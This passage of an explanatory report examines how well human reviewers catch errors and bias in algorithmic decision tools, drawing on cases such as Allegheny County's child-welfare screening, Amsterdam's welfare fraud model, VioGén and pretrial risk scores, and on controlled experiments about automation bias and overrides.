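A trigger can also fail for everyone if the model was trained on unrepresentative cases. Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation and set the trigger at a score of 0.56. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the applications in the training data were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas city staff had flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare. If that were the only difference between the two groups, a score of 0.56 would correspond to about a 9% chance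 that an application was worth investigating.

In a pilot from June to August 2023, the model increased the number of investigations but was hardly any better than staff at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the score that triggered an investigation had been set too low. An investigator could demand applicants' bank statements or visit their homes, so the cost of a review, c, included much more than an official's time.

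The model also wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at different rates, which a higher trigger wouldn't have solved. In an early test, it wrongly flagged about 18% of non-Dutch applicants and 14% of Dutch ones. The city adjusted the training data to close the gap, but in the pilot the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants. The city shelved the model that November.

The choice of measure also affects which group seems to be at a disadvantage. In the early test, 40% of the flagged Dutch applicants didn't warrant an investigation, compared with 33% of the flagged non-Dutch applicants. By that measure, the model was less accurate about Dutch applicants. But non-Dutch applicants were still more likely to face an unnecessary investigation, because the model flagged 53% of them and 35% of Dutch applicants.

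The DWP found a similar pattern. Its model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but staff rejected the referred requests at the same rate for both groups. Referrals were therefore equally accurate for both, yet a larger share of non-UK applicants had to wait while staff checked a legitimate request. The department decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime. It could test for only one protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people it referred had answered its equality questions. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis in February 2024 covered age, disability, marital status and nationality, and found significant disparities in all four.

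### Moving the trigger to fit the workload

A deployer that is short of staff can raise the score that triggers human review until the number of cases is manageable. Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk of further violence to women who report an abusive partner or ex-partner. The police use its score to decide how much protection a woman gets, not whether somebody reviews her case, but a shortage of resources creates the same temptation to raise the thresholds. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, cites the developers' three criteria for setting the boundaries between risk levels. The lowest boundary should miss few women in danger, most serious cases should score above medium, and the number of women at each level should be in proportion to the resources available to protect them.

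The evidence doesn't fully support Eticas's conclusion that the system gives out only as many "extreme" scores as the police can afford. The share of active cases at medium risk or above rose from about 6% in 2015 to 13% in 2021, while the total number of cases also grew, so the boundaries didn't work as a fixed quota. But the resource criterion does make a woman's risk level depend partly on police budgets, and an officer who sees a "low" score can't tell whether it reflects low danger or a shortage of police.

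Teresa's city can avoid this confusion by keeping two numbers. It should calculate p* from the harms and the quality of its reviewers, and separately record the higher trigger it has to use because it has too few reviewers. If p* is 5.8% and the working trigger is 15%, the city should publish how many tenants score between the two, so that councillors can see how many worthwhile reviews are missed for lack of staff.

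## A score-triggered veto in use: child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a computer model to score reports of child neglect since August 2016. A high score sets the decision to "investigate" unless a supervisor overrides it, which supervisors have often done. An early software fault let researchers study what staff did when the score was wrong.

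### From a phone call to an investigation

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse. The county may dismiss other reports, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, which made up 79% of the total in 2017. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) scores only reports the county may dismiss.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff use the tool. A call screener takes the call, gathers information and recommends whether to investigate. She then runs the tool and passes the file to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. The investigators who visit the family never see the score, according to an April 2024 research summary from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

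The score runs from 1 to 20. The first version made two predictions: whether the child would be in foster care within two years if the county investigated, and whether somebody would report the child again within two years if it didn't. The screen showed the higher of the two for the highest-scoring child in the report. Later versions predict only removal from the home, because a repeat report can have causes other than serious abuse or neglect.

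The county has also changed the rules for setting a default decision based on a score. The table uses the dates from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, the second of two evaluations the county commissioned from Stanford University.

| In force | Default is to investigate | Default is to dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Foster-care score of 18 or more | None |
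| November 2018 to October 2019 | 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or under | 10 or less, with all children 12 or older |
| From 26 October 2019 | 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or under | 12 or less, with all children 7 or older |

The county's 2024 summary gives the same scores as the last row, but says that the high-risk rule applies only if the household has a child younger than 16. The two versions differ only for households whose youngest child is 16.

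The county originally called the high-risk default a "mandatory screen-in", although a supervisor could override it by documenting her reasons. Since November 2018 the screen has displayed "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" in place of the number. Scores that meet neither rule have no default.

Cheng and colleagues report that 29% of the children in reports open to staff discretion scored at or above the threshold of 18 out of 20. Each point on the scale covers a twentieth of the cases used to build the model, so the top three points would be expected to cover 15%. A designer should count how many current cases a trigger would select before adopting it.

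Supervisors can override the default in either direction, since both kinds of error can do serious harm. A screener and a supervisor handle every report, whatever its score, whereas in Teresa's city thousands of suspensions go unreviewed.

### How often supervisors used the veto

Between December 2016 and November 2018, the county investigated 61% of the reports that scored in the mandatory range, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Staff rejected the default of investigating in the other 39%. The investigation rate was lower for reports outside the mandatory range, at 47% for the other high-scoring reports, 42% for medium ones and 31% for low ones.

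Other studies of the same years found lower override rates. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff rejected 34% of the flags they saw up to December 2017. Cheng and colleagues put the figure at 21%, but they counted children rather than reports. They also used scores the county had recalculated after finding the software fault, so their figure may include families whose flag never appeared on the screen. In its 2024 summary, the county cites an estimate of about a quarter from a 2018 study and says supervisors still override the defaults regularly, but it gives no newer rate.

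Overrides seem to have become less common under the later rules. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that staff investigated 82% of children under the high-risk protocol in the year from October 2019 and dismissed the other 18%. However, some of these children were in families with an open case, and by then staff had to investigate nearly all new reports about such families. Across all scores, 15% of children were in these families. If the share was the same among high-risk children, supervisors dismissed about 21% of those they were free to dismiss.

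Staff also investigated 19.5% of children under the low-risk protocol. That figure probably overstates how often supervisors rejected the low-risk default, again because it includes families with open cases.

The county had wanted more agreement. In its 2019 summary, it treated the 61% rate as an obstacle to consistent decisions, and it designed the new protocols to standardise most decisions at both ends of the scale. But it introduced a new model at the same time, so the fall in overrides could reflect better scores, a stronger default or both.

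The second Stanford evaluation also gives some evidence on whether the overrides were sensible. Staff dismissed reports about 928 high-risk children (a child is counted again for each new episode). Within 180 days, 36% were reported again and 2.8% (26 children) were removed from their homes. Among the high-risk children whom staff investigated, 9.3% were removed. Before the county had the tool, staff dismissed reports about 3,399 children who would have scored in this range, and 7.1% of them were in care within 180 days.

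Supervisors therefore seem to have been dismissing the less dangerous cases. The comparison may overstate how well they chose, because authorities are less likely to remove a child from a family they haven't investigated, and the pandemic kept many children out of teachers' sight. Supervisors may also have accepted the default too often, since investigators took further action for only 51% of the high-risk children they looked into.

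### What staff did when the score was wrong

During the tool's first year and a half, some database queries returned zero when they should have returned a count or a "yes". A family with a long history of contact with the county could appear to have none. Researchers later compared the scores staff had seen with scores based on the correct data.

A later and more cautious analysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, breaks down 10,946 reports. The displayed score was exactly right in 22% of them, too low in 53% and too high in 24%, though most of the errors were small. The high-risk flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had one, and it appeared by mistake on another 41.

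Staff paid attention to the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the investigation rate among families whose correct score merited a flag rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%.

But staff often investigated families whose displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The investigators, who hadn't seen any score, accepted more than half of the underestimated families for services, compared with 15% of the others. When a family should have had a flag, staff investigated at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared.

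Staff were less successful at catching false alarms. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake. If a flag counts as wrong when the correct score wouldn't have produced it, staff rejected 43% of wrong flags (the detection rate) and about 34% of right ones (the false-override rate). This small difference could be due to chance, because there were about 41 mistaken flags and the margin of error on the 57% is roughly 15 percentage points either way.

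The mistaken flags may have influenced staff. In the later analysis, wrongly flagged families were more likely to be investigated than similar families with no flag, and investigators were less likely to find that the families needed services. Fogliato and colleagues call this only a hint of automation bias because the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

The distinction matters for Teresa because her suspension is a false alarm, while the strongest evidence from Allegheny concerns the opposite error, in which software misses a problem and a person finds it.

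The fault also mostly affected families who had something in their records, because a false zero changes a score only if the true answer isn't zero. These families may have been at higher risk than others with the same correct score, and staff had plenty of evidence to find. Fogliato and colleagues therefore regard the results as good evidence that staff didn't follow the score blindly. The results are weaker evidence of how well staff would catch other kinds of error.

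Staff could make these corrections because they had heard what the caller alleged and could open the county's database, which still held the correct history. Many had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. As long as they judged the family on this information, they could make the corrections without realising that the score was faulty.

The tool displayed a score without the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of the inputs might have helped staff spot the false zeros. It might also have led them to trust the list and stop opening the original records.

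*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 follow-up by Cheng and Chouldechova, found that senior staff were far more likely to investigate than junior colleagues, even when the score was the same. A family's chance of an investigation therefore depended partly on who handled the call. Someone who investigates more families will accept more high-risk defaults and reject more low-risk ones whether or not the scores are right, so this finding doesn't prove that senior staff were better at finding errors.

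The first Stanford evaluation found no sign that the tool had made screeners more consistent with one another. But it included only 11 screeners, so it could have detected only a large change.

### Did the tool or the staff reduce racial disparities?

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the software had decided alone and every child with a score of 15 or more had been investigated. Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison, but counted reports instead of children and compared reports involving a Black child with all others. The table shows how many percentage points higher the investigation rate was for Black children, or for reports involving them.

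| | Before the tool | Software alone | Staff using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 11 | 20 | 9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 15 | 9 |

Both studies found that staff produced a smaller gap than the software alone would have. In Cheng and colleagues' data, staff investigated 2,403 fewer Black children and 407 more white children than the software-only rule would have. The cut-off of 15 gave one of the largest software gaps, but the staff's gap was smaller than the software's at every cut-off the researchers tested from 10 upwards.

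Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that staff overrode scores more readily for one race than another. The racial gap shrank because staff used information besides the score, regardless of race. This made decisions worse by one measure, since Cheng and colleagues found that the software predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than staff did. Their interviews suggest that staff had aims other than predicting those outcomes.

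The county gives more of the credit to the tool. Its 2024 summary relies partly on a 2023 study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who accounted for other changes over time by using reports that the tool didn't affect. They found that the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Among families the county investigated, the gap in removals fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points. The county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein among the tool's developers, so two of the three researchers had a stake in the result.

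The Stanford evaluations had broadly similar results. In the first, the gap in how often investigators opened a case narrowed. In the second, after adjustment for differences between the children, the gap in investigations fell from 5.0 to 3.4 points. The county's summary presents this as a 32% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a slight widening to a narrowing of 3.3 points. The evidence is stronger for high-risk children, among whom a 7-point gap disappeared.

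The summary also cites a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, in which a similar tool halved the gap in investigations. Randomised trials are better at isolating a tool's effect, but this one tested a different tool in a different county.

The second Stanford evaluation's unadjusted figures, by contrast, show the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children nearly doubling, from about 7 points to about 13. Before the tool, staff investigated 49% of Black children and 42% of white children. In the later period, they investigated 57% and 43%.

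The adjusted gap compares Black and white children with similar scores and histories, whereas the unadjusted gap compares all Black children with all white children. The two gaps can move in opposite directions. If the county investigated every child who scored 15 or more and nobody else, it would treat Black and white children with the same score identically. But 71% of Black children and 51% of white children in Cheng and colleagues' data scored that high, so the unadjusted gap would still be 20 percentage points.

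This explains much of the disagreement between the studies. A tool can make staff treat cases with the same score more alike while giving more weight to scores that are higher, on average, for Black children. However, the tool didn't cause all of the doubling. The mix of reports had also changed, and the county had introduced its rule on families with open cases.

Which gap matters more depends on whether a score of 18 means the same danger for a Black child as for a white one. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince point out that nobody knows the true rate of neglect in either group. The model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child, so if they have been too quick to remove Black children, the score may reflect that mistake, in which case treating equal scores equally would be a poor test of fairness.

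### Why overriding was common here

Unlike many reviewers, Allegheny's staff gathered the facts and made a recommendation before they ran the tool, so they had their own view to compare with the score.

Supervisors also had a practical reason to reject high-risk flags. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the county investigates as many reports as its resources allow. Dismissing a high-risk report saves an investigator's time. In Teresa's city, however, a reviewer who restores a benefit costs her employer money, so the city could copy Allegheny's software and screens and still get far fewer overrides.

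Some overrides probably came from distrust. The county's 2024 summary describes interviews with screeners who didn't know what data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different details to work out how it behaved. Distrust can encourage staff to check the records, but it can also lead them to reject good scores along with bad ones. Others felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. That pressure makes the high override rate in the early years more striking.

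The position of the trigger may also matter. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range but not extreme ones. A default attached to the highest scores therefore applies where staff are already most likely to take notice of the software.

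Experience may be the hardest condition to preserve. Staff who learned the job without a score will eventually leave, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff hired later will be as good at correcting the score's errors. A benefits office could give new caseworkers some files without a score, so that they learn to judge payslips for themselves.

At the end of October 2026, Allegheny County's website still described the tool as in use. By 2024, Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado were also using similar decision aids. That year, Allegheny planned to train new staff in how the tool works and to tell screeners which kinds of override had improved or worsened their decisions.

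## What reviewers catch in controlled experiments

The scoring fault in Allegheny County was an accident, and it wrongly flagged only about 41 reports as high-risk. In an experiment, researchers choose the errors or bias themselves, so they know what a reviewer should have caught. The results should worry a city that relies on its reviewers. People often reject a machine's advice, but in two of the main experiments they rejected good advice about as often as bad.

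### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany play the applicants. The applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, which measured how well they would do a job. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back, which measured how they would treat a lender.

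The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models, which also used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 professionals worked alone, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the generic AI's. The screen showed how each characteristic affected the grade, so a banker could see that an applicant had lost marks for being a woman. The researchers also warned the professionals who saw the generic AI's grades that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

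The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they did not follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time.

The AI still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals working alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the advantage for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, women and Italians were at a disadvantage. A team can therefore reject almost half of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, because slight influences in the same direction add up across close decisions.

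Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias. They also say the professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own discriminatory preferences. The evidence for this second claim is mixed, since personal preferences influenced choices just as much when there was no AI to override.

Money may have discouraged some professionals from resisting the generic AI. The generic AI predicted performance better than the fair one, and most participants would have earned more by always following whichever AI they had. Thirteen of them later took part in interviews and workshops and said their role was to represent their employer. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes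 are, but a caseworker in Teresa's city could easily share them. If the city warned her that the software was harder on foreign-born tenants, she would still need to know what the city expected her to do.

Kaya and Bogers (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, which analysed nearly 59,000 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there can look at a list of candidates recommended by AI or skip it. Recruiters who searched by themselves produced lists that were fairer to both genders than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more people.

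These recruiters could add candidates the AI had missed, whereas the professionals in the Commission's experiment had to pick one of two. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photos and gender. But the recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on how hard the vacancy seemed, so the study can't prove that the combination caused the improvement.

### When adjusting advice makes it worse

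A reviewer who can change a prediction may make it less accurate. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw 20 short profiles and chose whether to get advice from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected advice that was nearly the same from both sources, and told participants that the sources were equally accurate on average. One group had to accept the advice, while the other could adjust it.

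Participants who could not adjust the algorithm's predictions chose to use it 66% of the time. The option to adjust them raised that share by 7 percentage points and made participants more confident in their predictions, but the average error rose slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points.

Participants were also worst at fixing the biggest mistakes. They adjusted 60% of the recommendations that were off by at least 26 points and 64% of the others. When they made an adjustment, they moved the worst recommendations by an average of 9.6 points and the others by 11.3.

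If the worst recommendations count as wrong and the rest as correct, these reviewers had a detection rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 64%, which is slightly worse than overriding at random. The comparison is rough, because changing a forecast by a few points is a much smaller step than restoring someone's benefit.

The participants had only the information the model used, which probably explains much of the result. Nothing in a profile showed that a student had done surprisingly well or badly. A caseworker who sees only the payroll figures is in the same position with Teresa's file. The experiment is weaker evidence about a caseworker who can read the payslips and ring the hotel.

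The result on uptake is a temptation for deployers, because adding a reviewer could make people more willing to accept the software even if she makes its decisions less accurate.

### Does it help to decide first?

In an earlier study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) compared several ways of presenting a prediction. They recruited 1,156 online participants to estimate whether defendants would be rearrested or miss their trial, and 732 to estimate whether borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew.

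The researchers scored each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect prediction scores 1, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.75. The table gives the average scores.

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Person sees the model's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Person predicts first, then sees it and can revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
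| Person sees it and learns the outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People working alone made no better predictions about defendants than someone who answered 50% every time. The model helped them, especially if they had made their own prediction first, but no group did as well as the model. Participants also could not tell how accurate they or the model had been.

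Predicting first improved average accuracy, but a veto has to work in the cases where the software is wrong. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested such cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave its own rating, which contradicted the witnesses in the third case.

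Half of the participants rated each defendant before seeing the AI's answer. In the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66% of them got it right, compared with 37% of those who saw its answer first. But when both groups then had to confirm or change their ratings, only 43% of those who had judged first gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the others. That difference could have been due to chance.

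A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had much the same result. People who judged first formed better opinions, but after seeing the AI's answers, only about 30% of each group were right on all three cases the AI got wrong.

In the first experiment, 83% of participants rejected the AI's wrong rating, but only 39% chose the right one. Another 44% chose "medium". Counting every rejection as a catch would give a detection rate of 83%, more than double the share of errors that people corrected. Similarly, a benefits reviewer might sense that something was wrong with Teresa's suspension but restore only half of her benefit.

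Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion may work better in other tasks. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered first followed the AI's wrong suggestion less often and performed better, although they still showed some automation bias.

Hiding the score until the caseworker has recorded a view is therefore worth doing, but the caseworker may still change that view once the score appears. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide, using the AI as a second opinion, and sending any disagreement to another person or a committee. In Teresa's city, if the caseworker read the payslips and decided to keep paying but the software's assessment differed, a colleague would settle the matter.

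### Explanations, warnings and feedback

Green and Chen found that people given a list of the facts that had raised or lowered each risk score predicted no better than those who saw only the score. Many designers hope that such explanations will help reviewers notice errors. The explanations led people assessing borrowers to rely on the model more when it was more accurate, but people assessing defendants relied on it less when it was more accurate.

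In the Commission's experiment, an explanation and a warning together weren't enough to make professionals follow the discriminatory AI less often than the fair one. The experiment didn't cleanly test the effect of either one alone, because every professional who saw an AI's grades also got an explanation, and the warning came with a different AI.

An explanation can help only if the reviewer has something to check it against. "Income doubled in March" accurately explains Teresa's score, but a reviewer can spot the error only if they know, or can find out, that the March payment covered two months.

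In Green and Chen's experiment, participants who were told the outcome after each case scored lower than people who saw the model's prediction without feedback. They began to predict 0% or 100% more often, because in every case they saw, the event had either happened or not.

Other kinds of feedback may still be useful. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its own experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. If a monthly report showed a caseworker that she had missed 12 of 20 wrongful suspensions, she would have a pattern to learn from. The result of a single case might only teach her to overreact.

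Training may also help people judge when to trust an algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public who were similar in age and other characteristics. Everyone identified a possible military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm. Their education may be the reason, but the academy also selects its students, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

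### Following advice that confirms a belief

A reviewer may accept a machine's advice about one group and reject similar advice about another. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose work Gaudeul and colleagues cite, call this selective adherence. In their first experiment, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, the source of the advice made no significant difference.

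Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that officials who deal directly with the public trusted an AI recommendation if it confirmed their own professional judgement.

Green and Chen measured how strongly the model influenced each prediction, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means copying it. When the model rated a defendant as riskier than people otherwise would have, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones, a gap of 0.38. The gap was 0.07 among participants who had to make their own prediction before seeing the model's. This reduction in the gap is a better reason for hiding the score at first than the small gain in accuracy.

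Selective adherence could make a veto unfair even if the software treats everyone alike. Suppose caseworkers cancel 60% of wrongful suspensions for Dutch-born tenants but only 30% for foreign-born tenants. The average detection rate might look acceptable, but a foreign-born tenant would be much more likely to lose her rent money by mistake.

### A trial with a real judge

The best evidence from real decisions is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a risk score based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation. The judge chose between cash bail, which the person must deposit with the court to be released, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

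The judge's decision matched the recommendation 76% of the time when the judge saw it and 70% of the time when the judge didn't. The judge rejected 48% of recommendations for cash bail, the harsher option, and 11% of those for a signature bond.

It is difficult to know which rejections were right, because if the judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done without it. Random assignment partly solves this problem, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives a signature bond to more of these people in one group, the judge must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on fewer of them. The researchers could therefore compare the judge's error rate with and without the score, even though they couldn't calculate either rate.

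Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation did not significantly change that error rate or make the judge better at choosing which recommendations to reject. But the score alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because following it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, so it was useful to let the judge overrule it.

That counts in favour of a human veto, though the evidence comes from one county and a judge who had legal training, independence and a hearing in which to learn about the case. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions, but it found hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of wider research, concludes that such tools have had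 at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that much remains unknown about how judges respond to them.

### Why studies find both too much trust and too little

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. A reviewer can distrust a machine in general and still miss its mistakes. In the Commission's experiment, professionals appear to trust the AI too little if judged by how often they followed it, but too much if judged by whether its bias affected their choices. The Spanish participants likewise rejected the AI's wrong answer, but it still led them away from the right one.

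The alternative to the algorithm also matters. Sele and Chugunova gave people a choice between an algorithm and a stranger, and most preferred the algorithm. The professionals in the Commission's experiment compared an algorithm with their own judgement, and people tend to give their own opinion more weight than anyone else's advice.

People also respond to what they know about a system's accuracy. Agudo and colleagues describe a study by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi in which participants predicted reoffending, then saw a computer's prediction and learned that the computer's predictions were right 68% of the time. They changed their answers in only a minority of cases. Someone who believes a system is almost always right has less reason to check it.

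For the same reason, rare errors may be harder to catch than common ones. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI. With higher-quality AI, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters, a problem known as "falling asleep at the wheel". The Spanish experiments didn't test rare errors, since their AI was wrong in a third of cases. The software in Teresa's city is wrong in one case out of 20, so a caseworker could confirm a whole morning's files without coming across an error.

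### What detection rate to expect

Paid tasks are good at isolating causes because researchers can give two groups the same cases, change only when the score appears, and compare the results with a known answer. A benefits office can rarely do that with its past decisions.

These experiments are less useful for predicting how many errors an official will catch. Participants lose a few euros at most for a wrong decision, and they don't have a backlog, a manager with a savings target or phone calls from tenants. Most are also amateurs, and the evidence on whether that matters is mixed. Agudo and colleagues used laypeople partly because earlier research had found that they behaved like professionals, but the West Point cadets did better than the public.

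Officials may catch more errors than participants in experiments do because they know the rules and can ask for documents, but they may also catch fewer because errors are rarer in the decisions they review and they work for longer.

A city without its own data can therefore reasonably start by assuming that reviewers will catch about 40% of the errors that the file reveals. People corrected 39% of the errors in the first Spanish experiment, where the evidence against the AI was in front of them, and Allegheny's staff rejected 43% of the few flags that appeared by mistake. The 60% assumed earlier for Teresa's city now looks optimistic. At 40%, reviewers who read all 10,000 files would stop 200 wrongful suspensions instead of 300.

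For errors that the file doesn't reveal, the city should assume that reviewers catch them no more often than they wrongly override correct decisions. Reviewing such files does more harm than good unless the reviewer can get new evidence, so the city would do better to spend the money on obtaining payslips than on hiring more people to look at the same payroll figures.

Even 40% may be too high for an office where reviewers routinely agree with the system. The Spanish researchers modelled their task on RisCanvi, which rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Participants in the first experiment refused to endorse the AI's wrong answer 83% of the time, while officials using the real system disagree with it in only 3.2% of all cases.

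## What happens to the veto in working systems

Catalan prison officials disagree with RisCanvi in 3.2% of cases, which is fairly typical of people who work with such software every day. Officials accepted at least 95% of the software's proposals in three of the five systems in the table and rejected most of them in the other two.

| System | What the software proposes | Who can reject it | Share rejected | Period |
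|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-centre profiling, Poland | How much help an unemployed person can get | Counsellor | 0.58% | Reported in 2015 |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | A prisoner's risk of reoffending | Prison staff | 3.2% | Reported by 2024 |
| VioGén, Spain | A woman's risk of further violence | Police officer | 5% | Reported in 2022 |
| Pretrial risk scores, Kentucky | Release without cash bail | Judge | About two-thirds | After June 2011 |
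| Air-passenger screening, EU | People to investigate | Officer in a passenger-data unit | At least five in six | 2018 and 2019 |

In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite a labour ministry document for the Polish rate. Agudo and colleagues quote the rate for RisCanvi. The EDPS reports in its 2025 paper on human oversight that police followed VioGén's recommendation in 95% of cases, a figure it attributes to an external audit.

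These rates don't all measure the same thing. Spanish police may raise a woman's risk level but not lower it, so the 5% covers only cases in which they thought the software had underestimated the danger. Officials using VioGén and RisCanvi also fill in the questionnaire the score is based on, so they can influence the result before they see it, and when they accept it they are partly accepting their own assessment.

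### Judges who often said no

A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider a risk score soon after an arrest. The default for defendants at low or moderate risk became release without cash bail, but a judge could override it by giving a reason.

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, calculated that judges who followed the recommendations would have released about 90% of defendants without cash bail at the first decision, but judges released only 29%. Even if the score had favoured everyone they released, judges must have overridden the default for about two-thirds of the people it covered. The law initially changed how judges set bail, but they gradually returned to their old habits.

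Frequent overrides don't necessarily mean that the veto works. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges in a large US city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions. Most of them chose their overrides no better than chance.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm didn't have, and to react less to striking events. Encouraging every judge to override more often would therefore do little to improve decisions. A court would do better to find out what the successful judges look at.

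### A review that removed most matches

Airlines send passenger data to European governments, and software compares it with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out terrorists and serious criminals. Police officers then review the results and decide whether to investigate a passenger further (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, *Better together?*, 2025).

In June 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the automated screening of air passengers in *Ligue des droits humains*, case C-817/19. The judgment cites figures showing that at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be wrong matches when an officer checked.

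Several things probably made this easier than reviewing benefit suspensions. An officer with a fuller record can often see that two people merely share a name. Most matches are wrong, so she expects errors. Clearing a passenger also saves her colleagues an investigation. Allegheny County's supervisors had a similar incentive, and they rejected 39% of the tool's mandatory investigations in its early years.

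The court required governments to set clear, objective criteria for officers' individual reviews, and told authorities to prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's when the two conflicted. It also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria, partly because an officer couldn't work out why such a system had flagged someone.

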